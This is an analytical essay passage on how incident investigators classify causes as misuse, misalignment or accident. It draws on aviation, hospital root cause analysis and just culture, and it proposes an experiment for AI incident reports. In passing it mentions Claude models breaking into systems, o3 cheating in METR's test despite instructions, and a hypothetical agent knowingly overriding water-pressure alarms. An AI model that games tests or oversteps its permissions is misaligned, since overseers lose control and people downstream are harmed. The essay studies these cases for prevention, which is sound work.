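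The answer matters much more for prevention and law. Meat inspectors, laboratory regulators and police have different powers, so an investigator who gets the origin wrong will call in the wrong people. International procedures also fitted Sverdlovsk poorly. The UN secretary-general can now send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but an accidental leak does not count as use. A country could have complained to the UN Security Council that the programme broke the treaty, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

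### Whom to call about an AI incident

Distinguishing deliberate acts from accidents was most useful at the start of these investigations, when someone had to decide whom to notify and what to preserve. The distinction was much less useful as a summary at the end, because "deliberate" leaves out the Germanwings co-pilot's unreported illness, and "accident" leaves out Boeing's deception and the Soviet weapons programme.

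The water company could use the categories in the same way. If it suspected the operator on the morning after the taps ran dry, that would be enough reason to secure her messages and access records and call the police. If it also suspected the agent, it could call people who can test it. The company could do all this before deciding what caused the failure, while its engineers went on repairing the pumps and the approval system.

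Aviation has no real counterpart to misalignment, because aircraft parts don't have goals, and suspected misalignment calls for its own kind of evidence. The EgyptAir first officer died in the crash, so investigators couldn't test what he would have done if the captain had stayed in the cockpit. Anthropic's researchers could do something similar when they re-ran Claude's break-ins, but only because the records still existed. An AI company that suspects misalignment should therefore save the exact version of the model, its instructions and the state of its tools before updating anything, because a patched model may no longer show the behaviour that investigators need to explain.

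Independence is harder to copy. Annex 13 requires investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere, and the EgyptAir dispute shows why that may not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated break-ins by their own models and published findings that embarrassed them, but a developer will often have reasons to prefer "misconfigured test" to "misaligned model", or "user misuse" to either. ICAO suggests that a country with a similar conflict of interest let someone else investigate, or at least observe, which would suit an AI developer too.

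## Whether labelling the cause leads to better remedies

Google DeepMind's researchers group together AI risks that share safeguards, so they assume that knowing a risk's category helps a developer choose what to fix. Hospitals and airlines have long made a similar assumption about their staff. Under a policy called "just culture", when something goes wrong, managers first classify what a person did and then use that classification to decide how to treat them.

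### Just culture

The version best known in hospitals has three classes. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, set it out for health care managers in 2001.

| Conduct | Response | At the water company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error: the person did something they didn't mean to do | Console them, and look for what made the error easy | The operator silences the wrong alarm |
| At-risk behaviour: they took a risk without recognising it, or thought it was justified | Coach them, and remove the incentive for the shortcut | She turns off the approvals because everyone on the night shift does |
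| Recklessness: they knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk | Discipline them | She knows that the taps may well run dry, and turns the approvals off anyway to save herself work |

All three rows would count as accidents under the broad AI definition, so just culture subdivides the category that most needs it. European aviation law instead makes a single distinction, protecting front-line staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

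Just culture is a compromise meant to keep staff reporting their errors without excusing recklessness. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, a study of several hospitals, recounts how the early patient safety movement blamed errors on badly designed systems and held that individuals should not be blamed at all. Critics thought this went too far because it made systems responsible for everything. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* the analysis of risks attributes a similar concern to Reason himself, that the move away from blaming individuals has left nobody accountable. But hospitals need staff to report errors, and a nurse who expects to lose her job over a slip will keep quiet about it.

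The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that people draw the line between an honest error and a culpable act, usually knowing how badly things turned out, rather than finding it in the act itself. For him, the important question is therefore who gets to draw it. At the water company, that might be the manager who wanted a smaller electricity bill. If he calls the operator reckless, nobody has to ask what he told her about the bill.

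This is a strong objection to letting managers judge their own staff, but a weaker one to having classes. Any organisation that disciplines people has to decide which acts warrant it, and an independent panel with written criteria would probably decide more fairly than an angry manager with none.

There is little good evidence on whether sorting conduct this way makes patients safer. The effect is hard to measure, partly because a successful policy should lead staff to report more of their errors, which looks the same in the records as staff making more errors. Reason's North Sea example suggests that the threat of discipline may not prevent much rule-breaking.

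Judging the operator, even fairly, determines only how to treat her. If she silenced the wrong alarm because its button was next to an identical one, consoling her does not change the button layout.

### Three accounts of a dropped tool

If labels guide remedies, people who read different descriptions of the same accident should propose different fixes. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and colleagues (2018) tested a similar prediction with 93 construction company staff.

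The study used a real accident, in which one of two fitters tightening bolts high on a scaffold knocked a 3.8 kg tool off a bolt. The tool fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, but hurt nobody. Three groups of 31 participants each read a different account of the accident, and each participant proposed three preventive or corrective actions. Two coders who didn't know which account a participant had read sorted the actions into those aimed at people, such as retraining or punishment, and those aimed at the system.

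| Account | Actions aimed at people | Of these, punishments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's original report, a single story about what the fitters did and failed to do | 27 of 98 (28%) | 4 |
| An analysis of strengths and weaknesses in briefings, staffing, tools, surroundings and the task | 8 of 100 (8%) | 0 |
| The workers' own accounts, side by side | 5 of 97 (5%) | 0 |

Most proposals were about the system, whichever account people had read, but reading the original report made people more than three times as likely to direct proposals at the fitters. One reader of that report recommended "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew".

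The difference is large, but less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) implies, because the test appears to treat each action as a separate observation when each reader supplied about three. The accounts also contained different facts. For example, readers of the workers' own accounts learned that both fitters expected their risk assessment form to be "used against them" if something went wrong. A reader who knows that has a reason to propose changing how the company treats the form, whatever label the accident has. Heraghty and colleagues accept that the extra information may explain the result. They argue that an investigator's style largely determines what goes into a report. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't isolate the effect of the label.

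A recommendation can also be system-focused without being effective. The coders counted changes to documents and one-off actions, such as telling staff about the accident, as system-focused. A company could follow only system-focused advice and lengthen a form without fixing the gaps in its scaffold.

Experiments on news reports change less of the text at a time. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues varied how an article described a driver killing a pedestrian. Some changes were as small as adding "by a car" to a sentence saying that a pedestrian "was hit and killed", according to the Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020). Text that focused on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%, according to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023),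 a tip sheet for journalists based on the study. Another version, which connected the crash to others and described the road, increased support for pavements, crossings and lower speeds.

According to the tip sheet, changing the wording shifted blame, and adding context changed which remedies people wanted. That fits the scaffold experiment, where accounts with more background led to fewer proposals about individuals. Goddard and colleagues suggest that reporters who mention that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk should check whether there was one to use. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash lists Elaine Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors, and a reader given only that detail might well think first about pedestrians' behaviour.

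The cleanest test of a label's effect may be a 2004 experiment by Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg, described in Aerossurance's *Psychology of Blame*. People read a fake newspaper article about a train collision that injured scores of passengers, which blamed either a technical failure or the driver's error. They held the organisation less accountable when the article blamed the technology. An AI company can therefore benefit from calling an incident a malfunction, even if it chose, tested and sold the system. But Naquin and Kurtzberg measured accountability, and people who agree about who is responsible may still disagree about what to repair.

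### Stronger and weaker remedies

Hospitals investigate serious harm with root cause analysis, a structured method meant to find the conditions that made an individual's mistake likely. To find out what these investigations lead to, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined all 302 that one large American hospital reported to the state between 2001 and 2008.

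The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of the analyses, for a total of 499 solutions. (The abstract gives 731, but 499 matches the stated average of 4.7 per analysis.) The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the policy on counting sponges was effective as written and that human error had been a factor. It proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Surgical teams continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case.

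Kellogg and colleagues rate such solutions as weak on a scale that safety engineers have long used. The best remedy removes the hazard, the next best puts a physical guard in front of it, and the least effective warns people about it.

| Remedy | In a hospital | At the water company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the hazard | Take a dangerous concentrated drug off the ward | Give the agent no command that silences low-pressure alarms |
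| Guard against it | Use connectors that fit only the correct tube | Fit a separate switch that restarts the pumps when pressure falls |
| Warn people | Remind staff to check the label | Remind operators to leave the approvals on |

The ranking assumes that a warning works only if someone remembers it at the right moment, while a connector that doesn't fit prevents the error even when a nurse is tired. In related work by the same team, front-line staff and safety experts rated changes to technology and institutions as the most effective and lasting solutions, and counselling and discipline as the least. But these were judgements, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that no trial had tested root cause analysis or the solutions it produces. Nor can we conclude from the sponge cases alone that better solutions would have stopped the recurrences.

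The ranking weakens the claim that the category tells you what to fix, because the better the available remedy, the less the company may need to know about anyone's motives. Whether a weak remedy works depends heavily on the cause. A reminder can help an operator who forgot, but not one who wants the town to go dry, and the threat of dismissal can influence only someone who is making a choice. Removing the command that silences the alarms is a better remedy because it would protect the town from a forgetful operator, a saboteur and an agent pursuing its target. The online shop's 30-day hold worked in the same way.

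There are two important exceptions. The first is that a guard against an adversary has to be stronger than a guard against error, as the shop's attacker showed by targeting the holding area. The second is that some hazards are too useful to remove. A company that needs its agent to override some alarms has to rely partly on the agent's judgement, so when that judgement fails, the company has to find out whether the agent was ignorant of something or had a bad goal.

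"Training" also means something different for people and for models. Retraining a model changes every copy of it, so it is more like redesigning a machine than retraining one nurse. A staff reminder is closer to a line added to the model's instructions, which did little to stop o3 from cheating in METR's test. So a developer can't dismiss retraining as weak just because it would be weak in a hospital, but the developer still has to check that it worked.

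### When a label ends the inquiry

In the other 196 analyses at the hospital, the teams proposed no solution. One of the four final designations they could give a case was "standard of care met, no action needed". This made the decision about a remedy depend on whether the staff had done their jobs properly. A patient can come to harm even when everyone meets the standard, and the best remedy may then be to change the standard. On Piper Alpha, for example, most of the workers who followed the emergency procedure died.

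Two of the remaining designations were for care that had fallen short, one because of "systems" and the other because of an "individual practitioner". Kellogg and colleagues report the solutions for all cases together. Comparing the solutions under those two designations would be a simple test of whether teams that blame individuals recommend weaker remedies.

Labelling the cause before an investigation starts can also make the investigation harder. In *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a transplant patient who lost a new kidney after an error with a drug that prevents clotting. The furious surgeon complained to senior staff and blamed the error on "incompetence". The hospital's patient safety officer then tried to run a non-judgemental analysis and found it very difficult. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016) think the term "root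 cause analysis" is part of the problem, because it implies that there is only one cause, or a few. They argue that investigators too often produce a simple linear story when several contributing causes interacted.

Air crash investigators may do better, but studies of their reports disagree. In 2009, Richard Holden reviewed NTSB reports on American airline crashes and found that they attributed the great majority to people, often as the only cause. Holloway and Johnson looked at major NTSB investigations in several kinds of transport and found that the reports cited organisational factors more often than simple human errors. Part of the disagreement may come from what one counts. The Uber report lists the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's practices as contributing factors, so it would look like blame only if one counted probable causes alone. Judging a report's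 tone is harder still. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples* reads 8.5 of 17 more recent air accident reports as blaming individuals.

The argument about attribution may matter less for remedies than it seems. After the Uber crash, the NTSB aimed none of its recommendations at the operator. An investigator can conclude that a person caused a crash without recommending remedies aimed at that person.

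Shappell and Wiegmann, who created HFACS, tried to make the link between cause and remedy explicit. In two studies for the Federal Aviation Administration, they used NTSB recommendations to match safety programmes with types of human error. This matching can help identify gaps, such as when an airline has plenty of training for poor decisions but nothing for slips. We can't tell from it whether a matched programme works, because it is based on what investigators recommended rather than on what happened afterwards.

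Investigators' recommendations are often not carried out. HRZone, a trade site for personnel managers, describes a hospital where a patient died in 2005 and an inquiry made 46 recommendations. Five years later the hospital had completed 19. Even if labelling the cause led investigators to better recommendations, it would do little good there unless it also made them easier to carry out.

### The BMJ and the word "accident"

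In 2001 the *British Medical Journal* announced that it would stop using the word "accident" for injuries and the events that cause them. Ronald Davis and Barry Pless argued in the editorial that people often take an accident to be unpredictable and therefore unavoidable, but most injuries can be predicted and prevented. Readers who think of a car crash as bad luck have little reason to ask for a safer road.

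One objection to dropping "accident" is that the word indicates that nobody meant the harm. "Injury" covers stabbings as well as falls, so a writer who uses it instead has to convey the absence of intent some other way. Another objection is that people may not understand the word "accident" as Davis and Pless feared. When Deborah Girasek surveyed American adults in the late 1990s, most thought accidents were preventable, though many also thought they were unpredictable. That supports Steven Byrnes, who told David Krueger that calling an AI disaster an accident wouldn't stop people from blaming someone for it.

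No study seems to have measured whether the *BMJ*'s decision led to better prevention. Such a study would be hard to do because the journal's readers were already interested in preventing injuries, and road design and medical care were changing for many other reasons.

A more recent change in the United States is hard to interpret for the same reason. Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that in January 2022 the federal road safety agency removed from its materials the much-repeated claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, days after the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had criticised it. Within days, the Department of Transportation put a "safe systems" approach at the centre of its strategy. But the NTSB had been asking for both changes, so they probably had a common cause, and neither need have led to the other.

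### Would AI incident reports work the same way?

Most of this research compares blaming a person with examining a system, which is different from comparing misuse, misalignment and accident. A study showing that the label "operator error" leads to retraining is therefore weak evidence about whether the label "misuse" leads to better access controls.

The few experiments that compare intended with unintended harm tend to measure judgements rather than remedies. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes one in which people read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that the nurse had done it intentionally credited the patient with more mental faculties than those who read that it was unintentional, though the patient's condition was the same in both stories. If the belief that someone meant harm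 can change how people see the victim, it could also change how an investigator reads an ambiguous log.

People may also blame the machine in an AI incident, and how much they blame it seems to depend on who else was involved. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash, and they blamed machine drivers more than human ones. But *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine, and found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both had erred. Both also err in many AI incidents, where a user gives a careless instruction and an agent carries it out badly. If investigators share this tendency, they will be inclined to correct the user and leave the agent alone, though neither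 experiment tested what people thought should be fixed.

Real AI incidents can't easily show whether labelling the cause leads to better remedies. When Anthropic revised its explanation of the break-ins, its researchers also had new evidence, so one can't separate the new label's effect on the remedies from that of the evidence.

A better test would vary the label independently of the facts. Researchers could write one report of the night at the water company and give it to engineers under the heading "misuse", "misalignment" or "accident", or with no category at all. As in the proposed test of agreement, they would separately vary the agent's log to show either a misread alarm or a knowing override. The most informative condition would be the one in which the label contradicts the log. The label is doing harm if engineers follow it over the log, and it may be adding nothing if they follow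 the log instead.

Each engineer would have a limited budget, because someone who can recommend everything never has to choose. Coders who couldn't see the label would then record three things about each proposal:

- what it would change: the user's access, the model, the equipment around the model, or the organisation
- whether it would remove the hazard, guard against it or only warn someone
- whether it would have prevented the harm if the cause had been different

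The hospital and construction studies lack the last of these measures. A company seldom knows the cause for certain, so a remedy that works only if the label is right is risky.

A fifth group could get no category, only the question "Which control should have prevented this?", as Leveson's method would suggest. If that group proposed better remedies than the others, incident forms should ask about controls before categories.

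The study would need more people than the scaffold experiment had. Suppose 30% of engineers would tighten access when they see no label, and 45% when they see "misuse". To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 160 engineers in each group, or 800 for all five. They should also use more than one incident, and engineers with different backgrounds. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway (*Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*) studied the individual differences that arise even among investigators who use the same method.

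A developer that has preserved the system as it was could then replay the incident many times with each proposed remedy in place and count how often the harm recurs. Hospitals can't do this, because nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient to see whether a new counting policy would have prevented a sponge from being left inside. For misuse, the replay would need a person playing the attacker who knows about the remedy and is free to try something else, since almost any new barrier would look effective against a repeat of the original attack.
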